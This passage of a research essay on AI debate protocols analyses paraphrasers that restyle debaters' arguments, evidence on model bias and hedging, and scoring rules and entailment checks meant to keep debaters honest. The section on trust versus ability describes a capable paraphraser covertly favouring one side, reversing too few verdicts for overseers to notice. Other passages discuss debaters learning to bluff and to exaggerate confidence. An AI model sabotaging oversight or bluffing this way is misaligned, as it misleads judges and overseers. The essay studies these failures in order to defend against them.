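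An exact quotation can still mislead. Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors judges made with a single human expert to the expert obscuring the relevant evidence. In debates between people, an opponent could bring up that evidence, but 46% of judges' errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, such as missing an important passage.

Suppose the inspectors in the footbridge example had written that the deck was "sound under normal foot traffic but unsafe in icy weather". Side A could quote the first five words accurately and still mislead the judge. The paraphraser should not add the rest, because it would then be arguing for the other side. But the program could show the full sentence around every quotation from either debater. That would expose this omission, but if the warning were on the next page, the opponent would have to find it.

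The paraphraser has to preserve the words that introduce a quotation. If a debater quotes "a draft report" as calling the deck sound, and the paraphraser attributes the quotation to "the inspectors" instead, the quotation is still exact but carries more authority than it should.

Debaters might also put their own rhetoric in quotation marks to get it past the paraphraser. To prevent this, the program could protect only quotations it finds in the source or in an earlier turn and let the paraphraser rewrite the rest as ordinary prose. A debater could still quote a stirring passage from the source for its tone, but a limit like Michael and colleagues' 250 characters would restrict how much of it reaches the judge.

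## Experiments on paraphrasers' own leanings and limited ability

A program can restore every formula and quotation, but the paraphraser still rewrites the rest of the argument. It may restate one side's case more generously because of its own leanings, or it may not understand a case well enough to restate it. Both failures lose meaning, but a larger model might understand the arguments better and still favor one side.

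### Telling a leaning from a lack of ability

Researchers could detect a paraphraser's leaning by having it rewrite matched arguments for both sides and comparing how many claims it damages on each. Suppose two paragraphs have the same structure, hedges and kind of evidence, but one argues for a steel bridge and the other for a concrete one. Let L_A be the share of Side A's claims that the rewrite drops, weakens or changes, and L_B the same share for Side B. The paraphraser's tilt is the average of L_A − L_B over many such pairs. A paraphraser that damages 10% of the claims on each side has a tilt of zero. If it damaged only 4% of Side A's claims and still 10% of Side B's, it would do less damage overall but favour Side A.

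Researchers could test whether limited ability causes the losses in paraphrasing by having models of several sizes rewrite the same arguments. If it does, the losses should shrink as the models grow and occur mostly in technical passages.

A paraphraser's bias and its limited ability can look alike when one side's case is harder to state. A weak paraphraser will garble a technical argument more than a simple one, so if Side B always has the technical argument, the paraphraser will seem biased against Side B. The test therefore needs pairs in which each side takes a turn with the harder argument.

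### Essays about self-driving cars

The closest experiment to a test of paraphrasers' leanings is in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). It used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku under five instructions: improve the essay, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, or expand on its ideas.

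They turned each version into an embedding and plotted how far and in which direction each revision moved the essay. The students' own revisions were small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger, and all the models moved the essays in much the same direction, towards a region where no student's essay had been.

The instruction for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which asks for a full paraphrase. It is therefore a poor test of light editing but the condition most relevant to debate. Without the expert's comments, GPT-5 mini moved the essays by 0.24 and Gemini by 0.35 under this instruction, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 when correcting grammar. The comments, many of which concerned content, explain part of the movement under the grammar instruction. On a second embedding, these two models moved the essays about three times as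 far under that instruction when the comments were included.

Some of the changes affected an essay's conclusion or the argument for it. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude reversed this to say that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed, and dropped "perhaps". Another student listed four objections to self-driving cars before concluding in favour of the cars. When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs regulation.

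Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Their examples fit this conclusion, but they did not count how many essays' conclusions changed on each side. The movement in the embeddings could come partly from style, since the models also cut pronouns and added adjectives. A researcher could test whether the models favour one side by sorting the same essays by side, paraphrasing them without the expert's comments, and comparing how often each side's conclusion came out weaker.

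In a separate experiment, the same team had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness and found that heavy use of a model made essays more neutral. The heavy users had the model generate much of their text, so this result is about drafting rather than rewriting.

### Preferences that survive a paraphrase

Models also seem to favor the same kind of argument. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays by people in two public debate series with essays that five models wrote on the same questions. On questions with two sides, 76.1% of the human essays and 63.4% of the models' essays took a strong stance. The models also tended to support their positions with general principles where people cited specific examples, such as the flood damage from Hurricane Sandy.

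Kim and colleagues then took 550 pairs in which a person and a model had made the same main argument, and asked automatic evaluators which version was better. To check whether wording explained the evaluators' preference, they paraphrased the human claims sentence by sentence, with an instruction to preserve the content.

| Evaluator | Debates favouring the model's claim | After paraphrasing the human claim |
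|---|---|---|
| Skywork, a reward model | 84% | 78% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 78% | 85% |
| A model judge using the MT-Bench prompt | 87% | 78% |

Paraphrasing lowered the preference slightly for two evaluators and raised it for the third. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had extracted the claims from both kinds of essay, so the claims were probably worded similarly even before the paraphrase. The evaluators may have preferred something in the content, such as its generality. Kim and colleagues also suspect, from the results of a fourth evaluator, that the paraphrase damaged the human claims a little.

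For debate, this means a shared style will not necessarily stop a model judge from favouring the kind of argument models usually make. It is also a reason to watch for paraphrasers that replace a specific case with a general principle, since the judge may prefer the result and the opponent will have less to check.

### Political slant in summaries

News summaries provide much more evidence on slant, although a summary, unlike a paraphrase, has to leave things out. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. A language model rated each article and summary for its stance towards each party.

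The summaries were usually more neutral than the articles, but not equally for all sides. On average, 41.2% of the articles favourable to Republicans received a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of those hostile to Republicans. For Democrats the figures were nearly the same, at 34.9% for favourable articles and 33.3% for hostile ones.

This may reflect differences in how the articles expressed the stances rather than bias, as Xia and colleagues suggest after reading a sample of the summaries. If praise came mostly in loaded adjectives and criticism mostly in reported facts, an even-handed summariser would remove more of the praise. A debate paraphraser should do the same when one side relies on tone and the other on evidence. Only a test with arguments matched in tone and evidence can distinguish this from a leaning.

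Microsoft's Edge browser softened 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones. Checking facts would not have revealed this difference, because the browser's summaries were almost equally accurate for outlets on the left (88.5% of sentences supported by the article), in the centre (88.4%) and on the right (88.0%).

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, tested whether models can express both sides when told to. Nine models summarised 1,000 news articles, and Gemini 3 Pro labelled each summary as left, centre or right. The table gives the share of the commercial models' summaries whose label matched the requested leaning.

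| Model | Left-leaning summary requested | Right-leaning summary requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

Most of the failures came out as centrist. A paraphraser with this habit might unintentionally tone down a right-leaning argument more than a left-leaning one. But Kennedy and colleagues had no human labels, so Gemini may have just been less likely to recognise right-leaning text.

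Other tests found leanings in different directions. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), four models wrote "neutral" summaries of 1,018 reports on political events. Gemini's were somewhat closer than the others' to right-leaning coverage of the same events, and GPT's slightly closer to left-leaning coverage. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that Claude models represented left-of-centre speakers better, mainly by including more of what they had said. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), 13 open models combined several articles about one event and gave centrist content too little space and partisan content too much. Overseers therefore have to measure the particular paraphraser on the kind of question it will handle, since they can't correct for one known bias.

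These results are consistent with the finding by Belem and colleagues that a model's opinion of a scientific claim did not predict whether it made the claim sound more or less certain. That test measured only changes in certainty, and only for scientific findings. A paraphraser can keep every "probably" and still favour one side by what it omits or generalises.

### Rewriting that makes opinions more extreme

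Rewriting can move text away from neutrality. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in Britain write paragraphs on political proposals. A model then wrote its own version from the person's rating of the proposal, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the person could edit it. Other people rated both versions without knowing that a model was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the models made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

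The distortion was smaller when the model started from a full paragraph, as a debate paraphraser would. Across 20 scales, the average distortion was 4.8 points when the model was asked to rewrite the paragraph and 10.5 when it had only a rating.

Writers who had seemed unconfident gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who had already seemed confident gained 2.6. Some of this difference may be chance, because each paragraph had only about ten raters and a paragraph with an unusually low rating will tend to score higher the next time. But the difference matches the pattern Belem and colleagues found for tentative sentences.

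Röttger and colleagues tried to reduce the effect on extremity in a follow-up in which the models worked from bullet points. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference (the effect was 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it). The effect fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote several versions and a predictor trained on the earlier ratings picked the one readers would probably find closest to the writer's own stance. The chosen versions also sounded less confident, and the writers liked them less. Neither drawback would matter much in a debate, since debaters do not choose their paraphrase and the protocol is meant to remove borrowed confidence.

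A paraphraser that alters one debater's turns much more than the other's may make that debater more persuasive, which could affect the verdict. In another follow-up, the models' paragraphs persuaded readers more than the human ones only when they differed strongly from what the person had written, and then by 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

### Why a pull towards the middle can favour one side

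It might seem that a paraphraser that makes both sides more moderate treats them equally. A simple model shows when it does not. Place each turn on a line from −1, the strongest case for answer B, to +1, the strongest case for answer A. Suppose the paraphraser moves every turn a fraction k of the way towards a point m, so that a turn at s ends up at

s′ = (1 − k)s + km.

If Side A argues at +a and Side B at −b, and the judge adds the two, the balance before rewriting is a − b. Afterwards it is

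(1 − k)(a − b) + 2km.

When m is zero, the side that was ahead stays ahead, but by less, so a judge's random mistakes will decide more debates. When m is not zero, the balance of every debate also shifts by 2 × k × m towards the same answer. For example, if a = 0.8, b = 0.7, k = 0.2 and m = −0.3, the balance goes from +0.10 to −0.04 and the verdict changes from A to B, even though the paraphraser applied the same rule to both sides.

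The position that models treat as moderate may be closer to one answer than the other. One debate in *Argument Collapse* asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models converged on the view that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility, which sounds balanced but amounts to answering yes.

The wording of the answers can have the same effect. Suppose Side A says that a bridge is safe in all weathers and Side B says that it is not. A paraphraser that softens "all weathers" to "most weathers" has conceded the debate to Side B. Softening Side B's claim to "may not be safe in all weathers" weakens Side B's case much less.

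### Whether larger models are more faithful

*When Less is More* (2026) found that larger models preserved meaning worse in some conditions, which we would not expect if a lack of ability were the main problem. However, the task was quite different from paraphrasing. The researchers trained nine models, from 0.6 to 90 billion parameters, to compress a passage into a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) at three rates of compression. A separate model with 8 billion parameters then rebuilt the passage from the vectors alone.

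They compared the rebuilt text with the original word by word and also tested whether it still supported the right answers to questions. Some questions concerned facts that the researchers had deliberately made false, such as a statement that Einstein was born in France. Others concerned relations, such as who did what to whom or which item was the exception. These are the results for the Qwen3 compressors at the mildest compression:

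| Compressor size | Word overlap (BLEU) | Altered facts kept | Relations kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.95 | 83% | 83% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.94 | 83% | 82% |
| 4 billion | 0.94 | 84% | 83% |
| 8 billion | 0.94 | 83% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 0.97 | 74% | 69% |

The largest compressor reproduced the wording best but did worst on the questions. In one example, a larger compressor changed a blue-banded bee in the passage to a honey bee, which is more common. The smallest models were not the best either. At the heaviest compression, the 0.6-billion-parameter model kept 52% of the altered facts, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept 62%.

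A paraphraser can copy from the original text, whereas the rebuilding model had only the vectors, so the result does not show that a large paraphraser would be less faithful. But it shows that a knowledgeable model can replace what a passage says with what is usually true. In a debate, this would help the side that makes more false claims. If a debater writes that Einstein was born in France and the paraphraser changes it to Germany, the judge never sees the mistake, and the opponent seems to be correcting a claim that nobody made.

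Huang and colleagues scored how well models' ordinary summaries agreed with the source articles. As one would expect, the smallest model in each of the three families, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, scored lowest. In the Llama family, agreement kept rising with size, from 0.357 to 0.455. It peaked at 7 billion parameters in Qwen 2.5 and at 12 billion in Gemma 3, then fell slightly. Very small models therefore lose meaning, but beyond a moderate size, more parameters do not reliably help. This is consistent with the mixed effect of size on certainty that Belem and colleagues measured.

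However, news articles and encyclopedia-style passages are easy to understand. The gap between a mid-sized model and a large one may be much wider on the harder arguments that debate is meant for. To measure this gap, researchers could have models of several sizes restate a strong model's solutions to problems with known answers, then ask an expert which steps are still correct. Including flawed solutions would show whether the small models repair errors, hide them or add new ones.

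### The trade-off between trust and ability

The paraphraser that overseers can most easily trust may also understand the debate least, because a model too weak to scheme may be too weak to follow a long argument. For example, it may not notice that the seventh step is valid only because of a condition in the third.

In the earlier worked example, the judge was right 78% of the time without a paraphraser. Under the same assumptions, a weak paraphraser that garbles the decisive point in 20% of the debates decided by content would lower this to about 77%, while a strong one that garbles it in 5% would raise it to about 82%. But if the strong paraphraser were secretly working for the wrong side, it could cancel its benefit by reversing the verdict in fewer than 5% of those debates. Overseers would struggle to notice so few cases among ordinary errors.

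A weak paraphraser may also be biased. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, two of the weaker models left out so many speakers that the researchers could not detect any bias between parties. When one of these models, Phi-4, summarised the debates in stages, it covered more of the speakers, and a bias towards left-of-centre parties appeared. Finding no bias in a paraphraser is therefore reassuring only if it also loses little of the arguments overall.

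Overseers could ease the trade-off by having a weak paraphraser rewrite only the sentences it can follow and copy the rest, marking the copied ones. Some of the debater's style would still reach the judge in the copied sentences, and debaters might learn to write densely so that their sentences are copied. To limit this, the protocol could send copied sentences back to the debater for plainer wording.

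Alternatively, a stronger model from another developer could paraphrase the argument, and the weak trusted model could compare the paraphrase with the original. Comparing two texts may require less understanding than restating one, especially if the debaters can point out where the texts differ.

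## Experiments on whether stated confidence informs the judge

A paraphraser with a strict house style might delete "almost certainly" along with the bold type and the sneers. Whether the judge loses anything depends on how debaters use the phrase. Suppose they attach strong wording to 70% of their true claims and 30% of their false ones. A judge who starts out undecided about a claim should then, on reading "almost certainly", put its chance of being true at

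(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 70%.

Weaker wording should lower the figure to 30%. If exactly one side's main claim is true, a judge who picked the side with stronger wording, and tossed a coin when the wording matched, would be right 70% of the time, but would lose that advantage if the wording were deleted.

Training can destroy the signal, because a debater with a false claim can write "almost certainly" as easily as one with a true claim.

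| True claims with strong wording | False claims with strong wording | Chance that a strongly worded claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 41% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the third row, the false side has learned to bluff before the true side has, so strong wording is a slight sign of falsehood. A judge who still trusted strong wording would do better without it. In the last row, everyone uses strong wording, so the judge loses no information when it is removed.

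### Whether models' wording matches their confidence

A model's wording can help the judge only if the model hedges more when it is less sure. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and took the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They measured the confidence behind a marker such as "probably" by averaging these estimates over all the sentences in which the model used it.

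Within one set of questions, these averages were fairly stable. They predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across different sets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so the same model's "probably" can reflect different levels of confidence in a history question and a mathematics problem. The averages for different markers were also close together.

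Most models ranked their markers similarly across sets, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan excluded those sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedged is probably more informative than which hedge it chose, so a paraphraser would do more harm by dropping "probably" than by changing it to "likely".

Confidence here means consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

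Training can bring stated and actual confidence closer together. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, had models give a numerical confidence for each sentence and rewarded them when it matched the confidence estimated from repeated answers. The models also predicted how close this match would be. Training gave extra weight to better-than-average answers whose predictions were accurate. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning.

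A second model then turned the numbers into hedges and rewrote the answer to include them. This is close to a paraphraser's job, except that the rewriter did not have to guess how sure the writer was, because it had a number. But the trained models were answering questions, and their reward did not favour sounding surer than they were.

### Confidence during debates

Debaters gain from sounding sure, and they also seem to overrate their chances in private. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy motions among ten models. Each model privately stated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The two sides' figures should add up to about 100%, for an average of 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their final chance of winning above 75%.

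Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when each model debated a copy of itself and the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, so expecting a weaker opponent doesn't explain the rise. Models told they had exactly a 50% chance of winning started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. Showing both debaters the confidence figures did not significantly change their starting confidence. Instructing models to consider why the opponent might win reduced the rise most, to about three percentage points.

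Human debaters are overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

These figures measure how confident debaters are of winning, and a debater can expect to win with a false claim. Even if both debaters become more confident, the judge could still learn from the difference between their figures. Prasad and Nguyen couldn't test whether that difference predicted anything, because the motions had no known answers and their AI jurors often disagreed about who had won.

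In experiments where models discuss questions with known answers and then revise their responses, confidence is only weakly related to correctness. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), confidence after the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence after the first, but at only 0.10 with being right. Answers with a stated confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with about 58% for those at 0.9 or above.

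*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a Ministral model reported an average confidence of 98.1% on hard mathematics problems but got 14.4% of them right. Discussion also made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On one test, a Qwen model that revised its work alone was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. After discussion, the gap was only 1.4 points.

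Statistically correcting the scores sometimes helps. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), correction raised final accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5% in one pairing, but made no difference or did slight harm in other settings.

None of these models was rewarded for persuading a judge, yet their stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were correct. The confidence of debaters trained to win will probably be an even worse guide, unless something penalizes bluffing.

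### How judges react to hedges and strong wording

A judge should ignore confidence wording that carries no information, but early model judges did not. In 2024, Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took 823 pairs of one right and one wrong answer and added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "very confidently" without changing the content. For two of the five judges they tested, the table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer.

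| Right answer | Wrong answer | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 93.3% | 77.0% |
| Plain | Hedged | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Hedged | Plain | 88.3% | 46.8% |
| Strong | Plain | 90.9% | 67.4% |
| Hedged | Strong | 90.3% | 52.2% |
| Hedged | Hedged | 93.1% | 78.9% |

The judges penalised hedges most, but they also penalised strong wording relative to plain wording. A debater facing these judges would do best to state every claim plainly, whether true or false. When both answers in a pair were hedged, accuracy stayed close to its original level, which supports giving both sides the same style. Even so, Llama 3 8B changed its verdict on 22.1% of those pairs, about equally often in each direction.

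The penalty was large enough to reverse a ranking of models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

Lee and colleagues added the phrases regardless of whether an answer was right, so ignoring them was the correct response. But if honest debaters hedged only their doubtful claims, it would be sensible for a judge to trust hedged claims less. The test also included phrases like "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably read as declining to answer.

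Newer judges are harder to sway. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 351 pairs so that the worse answer sounded more assertive and the better one less so. The rewriting turned 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones, compared with 10.3% for o4-mini and 35.3% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The share was 68.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained as a judge, so training a model to judge does not by itself make it resistant. The figures for strong judges may be too low, because another strong model had first removed every rewritten pair in which it no longer preferred the better answer.

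Nine people also graded answers for Lee and colleagues, and their accuracy was 87.3% on answers with plain or strong wording and 87.0% on answers with hedges. But the graders had a reference answer to compare with, whereas a debate judge has none and may have to rely on how sure a debater sounds.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an experiment in which human judges stated their confidence in a verdict before and after either a debate or a session with a single AI adviser. The researchers scored these judgments with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335 and left many judges sure of wrong answers. The experiment did not vary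 the adviser's tone, so the harm may have come from its one-sided arguments rather than its tone.

### Deleting, preserving or translating confidence

A house style can treat confidence wording in three ways. The table applies each to this claim from the footbridge debate: "Corrosion has probably eaten no more than 4% of the main cable."

| Policy | What the judge reads | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
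| Delete | Corrosion has removed no more than 4% of the main cable. | An estimate looks like a measurement |
| Preserve | Corrosion has probably removed no more than 4% of the main cable. | Debaters can still pick whatever wording wins |
| Translate | It is likely (66–90%) that corrosion has removed no more than 4% of the main cable. | Someone has to place "probably" on the scale |

A paraphraser could delete words like "undoubtedly" but keep hedges, since only deleting a hedge makes a claim stronger. This has some appeal because a hedge weakens the debater's own case, so the debater has less reason to fake it. But if the judge penalizes hedged claims, as the early model judges did, training will teach debaters to stop hedging.

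Translation avoids this if every claim on both sides carries a term from the scale, because then neither side alone appears to have doubts. It also stops a debater from using ever stronger adverbs.

The debater should choose the confidence term, because a paraphraser guessing it from the prose can add the certainty errors that rewriting already causes. The debater could instead give a probability for each claim and have a program look up the matching term, a step that a small model might get wrong. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of sampled probabilities and asked them to pick one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices were on average 0.08 from the middle of the official range. For the other models with reported figures, most of them small, the average error was between 0.24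 and 0.41. Stating the underlying probability in the prompt did not help, so the difficulty lay in choosing the term.

### How people and models read fixed scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and US intelligence agencies have used such scales for years. In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability above 66% and "very likely" one above 90%. *ICD 203*, the directive that sets standards for US intelligence analysis, requires analysts to choose their terms from one of two fixed lists. One of them runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

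Readers often don't know or don't use the official meanings. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Each answer's score was based on its overlap with the official range. For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so an answer of 1–15% shares 10 of the 19 points that the two ranges cover together and scores 53%.

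The average score was 32% when readers saw only the words and 66% when the range appeared in brackets after the term. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up note helped much less. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with IPCC sentences that found a smaller gain. About 40% of readers' interpretations agreed with the official meaning when the range was in the text, compared with 27% when it was in a linked table. Readers opened that table only about one time in eight.

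The overlapping IPCC ranges may have confused people, since a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* states that readers also tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. In a debate, this would make a well-supported claim and a doubtful one seem closer in probability than the debaters intended.

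Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% for EFSA, 66–100% for the IPCC and 60–90% for NATO. A debate protocol should therefore print the range every time such a term appears and use ranges that do not overlap.

A broad range hides differences that may matter. Claims at 67% and 89% would both be "likely", although the second is far better supported. Budescu (2016), a psychologist who studied how readers interpret IPCC terms, proposed letting IPCC authors give a narrower range when their evidence justified it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)". Debaters could do the same, or the protocol could use only the number.

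Model judges interpret most of the terms much as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), 19 models assigned probabilities to 11 terms and ranked them in the same order as people did, though the models' numbers were generally somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. People also disagree with each other about "possible", with some placing it near zero and others near 50%, so a house style should avoid it.

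The models saw each term alone, but Petridis and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they already believed the statement attached to it. A judge might therefore read "likely" as a higher probability when it comes from the side the judge favours, which is another reason to print the number.

### Making overconfidence expensive

A scale that every reader understands does not by itself make debaters honest. If stating 99% carries no greater penalty than stating 70% and impresses the judge more, training will push debaters to state 99% for every claim. The scale is then no more informative than "almost certainly" was. To prevent this, training has to penalize debaters when they are confident and wrong.

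The penalty can be the Brier score. If a debater states a probability p for a claim, its penalty is (1 − p)² when the claim is true and p² when it is false. A debater that believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true therefore minimizes its expected penalty by stating p = 0.7.

| Stated probability | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
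| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

A debater's expected penalty is lowest when it states its real belief. If that belief is q, stating p instead adds (p − q)² to the expected penalty, so large exaggerations add much more than small ones. Stating 90% adds 0.04 when the debater's real belief is 70%, but 0.64 when it is 10%. This could make stated confidence informative again, because the debater with the false claim is penalized far more for sounding sure.

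Even with the penalty, a debater gains from exaggerating its confidence if doing so helps it win. Suppose a win is worth 1 and every extra 10 points of stated confidence raises the chance of winning by 2 points. With the penalty at its basic size, a debater that believes 70% does best to state 80%. If the overseers multiply the penalty by five, it does best to state 72%. A larger penalty never quite eliminates the exaggeration, but can make it too small to matter much. Adding each side's penalty to its opponent's reward would keep the debate zero-sum.

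Other scoring rules penalize near-certain false claims more heavily than the Brier rule does. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses a reward based on logarithms to train cooperating models to state calibrated confidence. As stated confidence in a false claim rises from 70% to 99%, the penalty rises from about 1.2 to 4.6 under the standard logarithmic rule but only doubles under the Brier rule.

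Any such rule needs someone to determine whether the claim was true, and debate is meant for questions on which the overseers can't easily do that. Scoring against the judge's verdict instead would reward debaters for predicting whether they will persuade the judge. A debater whose false claim persuades the judge nine times in ten would minimise its penalty by stating 90% confidence.

The overseers could instead score only a random sample of the claims they can check, chosen after the debate. If they check 5% of all claims and multiply each penalty by 20, the expected penalty stays the same, as long as debaters can't predict which claims will be picked. But some claims will be impossible to check, and debaters may learn to bluff on those.

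Mixing in questions with known answers would help only if debaters kept the same habits on the hard ones. Liu and Cohan found larger errors when moving between sets of questions, which suggests that this would not happen automatically. Debaters could also lower their average penalty by adding obvious claims at 99% confidence, so the overseers should score only claims that the opponent disputes or that the verdict depends on.

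## Tests of methods for checking a rewrite

In the protocol's fourth step, a checker compares each rewrite with its original. Matching text is enough for formulas and quotations, but checking the surrounding prose requires comparing meanings. An automatic checker can do part of this work, and the debaters can do another part, since they know what they meant.

### Testing each claim in both directions

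The usual automatic method relies on entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. It has four steps.

1. A model splits the original turn and the rewrite into single claims that make sense on their own.
2. It pairs each original claim with the closest claim in the rewrite.
3. For each pair, a checker tests whether the original entails the rewrite and whether the rewrite entails the original.
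4. A program flags unpaired original claims as lost, unpaired rewritten claims as added, and pairs that fail either test as changed.

The table shows the third step applied to a claim from the footbridge debate: "Corrosion has probably removed no more than 4% of the main cable."

| Rewrite | Original entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails original? | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion has removed no more than 4% of the main cable. | No | Yes | Strengthened |
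| Corrosion may have removed no more than 4% of the main cable. | Yes | No | Weakened |
| Corrosion has probably removed more than 4% of the main cable. | No | No | Changed |
| It is likely that corrosion has taken 4% of the main cable at most. | Yes | Yes | None |

A checker that tested only whether the original supports the rewrite would pass the second version, even though it makes the debater sound less sure, while one that tested only whether the rewrite supports the original would pass the first.

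Real rewrites contain both kinds of error. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) lists changes models made when rewriting scientific texts. One rewrite described a titration procedure that the original never mentioned, so the original does not entail the rewrite. Another narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians", so the rewrite no longer entails the original. A third used the abbreviation "MnSOD" without the full name, which could confuse a lay judge even if the rewrite passed an entailment check in both directions.

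A flag is more useful if it states what the rewrite added. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) defines the residual of two statements as the smallest addition to the weaker one that recovers the stronger one. For the bad rewrite of the footbridge argument, which left out the exception about the river, the residual is "the bridge can reopen even if the river rises above the lower anchor". A reviewer can see at a glance that Side A never claimed this.

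The first step, splitting the text into claims, can hide errors. If the splitter drops "unless the river rises" from the original, the bad rewrite will match all the claims that remain. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tries to prevent such losses by having a model work through each sentence in stages. The model keeps the part that someone could check, replaces words like "it" with what they refer to, notes relationships such as negation, and then separates the claims.

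Splitting can also hide an error when a rewrite merges two hedged claims. Suppose a debater writes that the north anchor is probably sound and that the south anchor is probably sound, and the paraphraser writes, "Both anchors are probably sound." That can be read as saying that there is probably nothing wrong with either anchor. But if each independently has a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that both are is only 36%. A splitter may turn the merged sentence back into the two original claims, and the checker will then find nothing wrong. The splitter should therefore leave a claim whole when one hedge covers two things together.

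### How accurate the checkers are

Most benchmarks test only one direction, whether a source supports a text that a model wrote from it. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, ran six current models on 2,675 such texts, which people had already marked for unsupported or contradictory content. Three of the models scored about 82.6% on balanced accuracy (the average of the share of faulty texts flagged and the share of sound texts passed), but they made very different mistakes.

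| Checker | Faulty texts missed | Sound texts flagged | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |

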